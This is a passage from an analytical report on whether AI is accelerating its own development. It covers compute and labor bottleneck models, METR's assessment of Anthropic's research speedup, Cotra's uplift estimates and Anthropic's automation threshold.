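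Forethought raises a further objection to the second model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of full-size experiments the world has enough chips to run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a lot over the same period.

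Better algorithms don't automatically remove the limit. Chan and colleagues note that in the second model, better algorithms make experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same factor, so the company can't run any more full-size experiments than before. This assumes the company uses the gain to train a more capable model. If it only wants a faster successor with the same abilities, and that successor needs half as much training, the same chips can run twice as many full-size experiments. The AGI in the hypothetical case is therefore in a better position than one trying to build something more intelligent.

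Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly give some teams more labor and others more computing power. As a cheaper alternative, companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Small tests and large models

Chips would matter much less if experiments on small models showed what works on large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they do. It examined an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements of that period. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient,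 much less than the 21.7 times expected if their separate effects multiplied. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy standard, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend held up to the scale of 2023's training runs, even an early form of the transformer would have about a 350-fold advantage. The other large gain came from correcting the balance between model size and training data, which reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

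An AGI limited to small tests might therefore have rated the transformer as a useful but unremarkable improvement. Some ideas might even make small models worse but large ones better, and the AGI would probably reject them.

The figure of 350 is an extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the models of 2023 used hundreds of thousands of times as much training compute. A slightly different trend for the LSTM would change the result a lot, and few people have tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs. The experiments also leave out everything invented after 2023. But the advantage grew from about 8 to 29 within the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so the benefit of at least one very important idea does depend on scale.

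If gains depend on scale, fixed hardware can also make good ideas useless. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which AI capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithm quality. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until there are more chips. Real algorithms are surely not that rigid, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ideas. Still, a milder effect could be decisive. In a later article on data, Forethought estimates that if holding training compute constant would halve the rate of progress, r would halve too, which would reduce Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 for language models to 0.95.

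*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for testing ideas on small models. It argues that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from small models mainly because they don't tune them properly. Every training run has settings, such as how much to change the network after each attempt, and small models are very sensitive to them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for the smallest models, which had 4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. Lourie and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and performance when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. With 256 combinations, they found a clear relationship, which predicted the results of models several times larger.

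Lourie and colleagues then tested the method on the old question of whether a transformer should rescale its signals before or after each processing step. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Their method gave the same answer with about 1,500 small training runs, which together used as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion-parameter model. Small runs take so little compute because compute rises with the square of model size when the training data grows in proportion. One run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

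The AGI could do this kind of work very well, since it involves hundreds of runs that each take little compute and a lot of careful analysis. But Lourie and colleagues knew the right answer when they started. Under one reasonable assumption, their results actually suggested that "after" would work better in models far larger than those they tested. They warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate that far, and that the method doesn't work for comparing training data. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, and the leading models are probably thousands of times larger.

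Small tests can probably eliminate many bad ideas and improve the estimates for good ones, but the AGI would still need some large runs to find out which ideas work at scale. This is better evidence that the AGI could cut its experiments by two thirds than that it could do without them.

### Waiting for the training run

Even with plenty of chips, the final training run takes time. If every successor needs a new three-month run, there can be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast, but only if each generation brought a large improvement.

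One way around the wait is to keep improving the same model after its main training. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this takes much less time than training a new model. But like rewriting the code that runs the network, it probably won't be enough for an idea that changes the network's basic layout. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such workarounds can go.

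Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could also shorten training runs. Suppose training efficiency doubles with each generation and the company splits the gain evenly between a shorter run and a better-trained model. If the first run takes 90 days, the next four take about 64, 45, 32 and 23 days. The five runs take about 250 days in total instead of 450.

Companies have so far done the opposite. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training time to reach about nine months around 2027, and says that runs longer than nine months wouldn't make economic sense. Developers have evidently preferred more capable models to ones that finish training sooner. That could change if a company had AGIs waiting to use each new model in their research.

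### Running short of data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human experts may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers already train models partly on the models' own attempts at problems, which a program can check. Much of AI research suits this approach too, because an AI can try a change to a training program and measure the effect. A successor that only has to think faster is easier still to train, because it doesn't need to know anything new. The company can reuse the AGI's training data and add the AGI's own answers as examples.

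Forethought identifies two problems that could slow progress toward more capable successors. The first is that today's AI learned about transformers from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AGI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and its successors may understand the new design less well than the old one. The AGI could write the material itself, but this would take time and computing power. The second problem is finding good enough examples for AI to learn from. Companies can now pay experts for better examples, but no experts exist above the human level. AI would have to produce better examples than any it had seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer.

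Forethought argues that both problems would delay an explosion without stopping it, because they would make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. The weak point is the assumption that the proportion stays the same, since nobody knows how hard it is to produce good training data far above the human level. In this example, if the multiplier of 1.5 grew by a third with each step, every step would take 18 months and progress would stop accelerating.

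### Feedback from the physical world

Testing a medicine takes trials, and testing a crop takes a growing season. An AGI trying to cure a disease would spend much of its time waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. Designing a faster network involves much less waiting, since the AGI can test and time the network inside a data center.

A network trained only on problems in a data center could still do badly outside it. Forethought replies that trained networks often transfer poorly to new tasks, but the methods for training them transfer well. The AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. An AGI could develop a better training method in a data center and use it to train systems for the outside world. Those systems would still have to collect some experience there, and the company would have to wait to see what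 went wrong.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

The AGI could also get better chips, and more of them. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and code. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

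The main delay in the software loop is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but on recent trends they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A new factory takes years to build. The table shows what a tenfold increase in thinking speed would do in each loop, assuming that every project starts with thinking that would take the AGI six months at its original speed and that a factory takes three years to build.

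| Loop | What the AGI could do | Wait after the thinking | Total time before | Total time after | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Design a network that does less computation | 3 months | 9 months | 3.6 months | 2.5 times |
| Chip technology | Design a chip that runs the same network faster | 12 months | 18 months | 12.6 months | 1.4 times |
| Chip production | Plan a factory and direct the robots that build it | 36 months | 42 months | 36.6 months | 1.1 times |

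Faster thinking helps most with software and hardly at all with building factories, unless the AGI also finds quicker ways to build them. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. One reason is that chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, which leaves little for an AI to learn from. Another is that chip experiments have to happen in the physical world.

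Meanwhile, the supply of chips is growing without the AGI's help. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. New chips raise any limit that a shortage of computing power puts on research. But if the capacity for thinking keeps growing faster than the capacity for everything else, experiments will take up a growing share of research time.

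The slower hardware loops may be more powerful in the long run. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a loop could keep accelerating by itself, once AI does all the work, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are rough judgments that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The hardware estimates are higher because past research on chips has produced such large gains, and because twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many new ones. If the AGI's software improvements ran out, its owner could still turn to hardware, but each round of improvement would take a year or more instead of a few months.

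## How much AI now speeds up its own development

AI companies already use each new model in their own research, and in 2026 some began publishing figures on how much this helps. Anthropic has published the most and has let outsiders study its internal data, so nearly all the detailed evidence comes from one company.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared programs. Tom's Hardware reports two other results from Anthropic. Claude succeeded on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks 76% of the time in May, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

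Speeding up training code is close to what the hypothetical AGI would do. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code wastes nearly all of its computing time, and the code that trains Anthropic's leading models presumably wastes much less.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. An AI model may use 50 lines where a careful engineer would use 20. Writing code is also only part of research, and people who can get code with almost no effort will ask for programs they would never have bothered to write.

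In a survey of AI users published in May 2026, METR distinguished speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (how much more useful the work is). Suppose a researcher who could draw two charts a day by hand now has AI draw 20 in a day. The 20 charts would once have taken ten days, so the researcher might report a tenfold gain. But if only two of the charts were worth having, AI has saved a day's work at most.

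Code volume is still some evidence of how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase in code. All of them implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In a simple model of this kind, research output grows with the square root of the amount of code if other inputs stay fixed, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, research output only doubles.

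Anthropic also rates its AI research by how much of the work AI does, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

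If AI did that 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, so the 26% doesn't measure the speedup. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and AI do together.

### METR's assessment

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to METR's description, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic gave them access to test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

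In its November 5 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

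This estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The newer models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

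METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup didn't come from faster growth in training compute, though compute may still have grown without accelerating. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this number very uncertain. If it means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times.

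Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, since a new kind of model can speed up progress whether people or AI systems invented it. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and contributes less by working alone, though METR saw signs that this will soon change. METR found no clear evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would hold back progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

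### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

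We therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like. Its staff disagreed about the evidence, much of which fits several explanations. But METR does not take payment from AI companies for its assessments, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies give it free use of their models.

The index also covers mostly tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI developers can most easily train for. The Claude model that failed the shadow evaluations was close to expert level on TasteVal, where it had a score to guide it. Anthropic could be improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks but with a much smaller speedup in choosing good research questions.

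The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. METR thinks Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that progress was 20% below normal, for example, the increase over a normal rate would be about 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

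Anthropic's staff report much bigger gains. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, those who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally faster. METR had also criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

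### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. She arrives at a speedup of about ten times in three steps.

Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

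**Labor.** Researchers need experiments as well as thinking time to find better algorithms. Cotra weights the two equally, assuming that the pace of algorithmic progress is the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. This makes the elasticity of substitution, σ, equal to 1. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

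A company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose that at the old pace, the combined research effort had to grow by 50% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. After six months at double the pace, the company faces a full year's increase in difficulty but has had only half a year's growth in staff and chips. To make up the difference with labor alone, it needs 50% more uplift, or 6 instead of 4. Given the company's actual history, Cotra guesses that the uplift today is about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

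The result depends heavily on the second step. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Assumption | Labor uplift if algorithms improve twice as fast | Labor uplift if algorithms improve three times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's model | 4 | 9 |
| Labor matters twice as much as experiments | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Labor matters half as much as experiments | 8 | 27 |
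| Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend | 2 | 4.5 |
| Labor replaces experiments more easily (σ = 2) | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| Labor replaces experiments less easily (σ = 0.71) | 5.2 | 22 |
| Labor replaces experiments with great difficulty (σ = 0.5) | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, the shortage of experiments would keep progress just short of doubling, so no amount of labor could explain the speedup. If METR is right that AI labor is the main cause of the speedup, its finding is therefore some evidence against the view that chips strictly limit research.

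METR's uncertainty about the starting figure matters just as much. Cotra's first two steps give an uplift of 2.1 to 2.6 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 16 to 25 if it is three times as fast. Her estimate of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are so rough that this could be a coincidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, estimated that a fourfold labor uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps would make it 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting a fourfold uplift at the time.

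Cotra means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more than the output of a ten-person team, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same effect by hiring, however many people it took on. The number of AI agents is also a poor guide to the speedup. Anthropic had about 30,000 working at once on its main internal platform in August, when overall progress was only about twice as fast as before.

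The AGI in the hypothetical case would provide almost this kind of uplift by designing a successor that thinks ten times as fast. If such successors replaced a company's AGI researchers, algorithms would at first improve about 3.2 times as fast by Cotra's arithmetic, and overall progress would be 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. That would be a big change for a company, but far less than tenfold, because faster thinking wouldn't give the company more chips.

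Cotra expects the uplift to keep growing as the models improve, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found faster progress over one year, which isn't enough to show that the gains will keep outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes both conditions in detail.

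Progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation also has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration has to look likely. Anthropic's policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. Cotra calculates that doubling their productivity would make overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

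On November 2, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said in a filing that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 9, it said that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future progress.

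A safety rule can reasonably count expected progress, because by the time an acceleration appears in test scores, much of the faster research has already happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The company hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it removed related forecasts from METR's assessment.

Anthropic may also have been close to the threshold for some time. In August, it reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations lean toward thinking it hadn't. Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

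In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" but was not yet fully autonomous, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. According to McCandlish's November statement, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic said in its November 2 filing that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new leading models without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

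### Targets at other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and other companies' claims are harder to test. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that a rapid version isn't necessarily desirable, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", though people were still involved. He thought full automation might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027.

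A target date is weak evidence about what a company will achieve, especially when the company is trying to attract investors. Extrapolations from the automation scale are not much stronger evidence. Mowshowitz quotes one by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The tasks AI hasn't taken over by then may be the hardest to automate.

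Field and colleagues finished their 25 interviews just before Anthropic's progress sped up. Anthropic's experience so far fits the gradual path from coding to discovery that most of the interviewed researchers expected, since its models became much more useful as assistants before they could work alone. We can't tell from the interviews how long the next stage will take.

### Which definitions the evidence meets

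AI companies met the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

The feedback definition is stricter, and Anthropic probably meets it. If METR is right about the cause of the acceleration, Anthropic's models are helping the company build better models sooner, and those better models then help more. The staff polls are weak evidence that newer models help more, but those models' better results on TasteVal support this.

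Anthropic does not meet Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement because people still direct the research. Under Yudkowsky's account, it qualifies in some respects but not others, as does any human team with AI assistants.

Self-sustaining acceleration would require progress to keep speeding up with no growth in researchers or chips. METR compared the average pace in two periods, so its main result could reflect a single jump in speed as easily as a continuing rise. METR also ruled out only faster growth in training compute, which is a much weaker condition than no growth. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, but it doesn't include Anthropic's newest internal models.

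Anthropic's progress is also well short of an intelligence explosion. At twice the old pace, two years of progress take one year, but fitting them into three months would require eight times the old pace. By Cotra's arithmetic, that would take a labor uplift of roughly 130 to 225, even without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI that only assists people is unlikely to provide that much, because the people would soon become the slowest part of the work.
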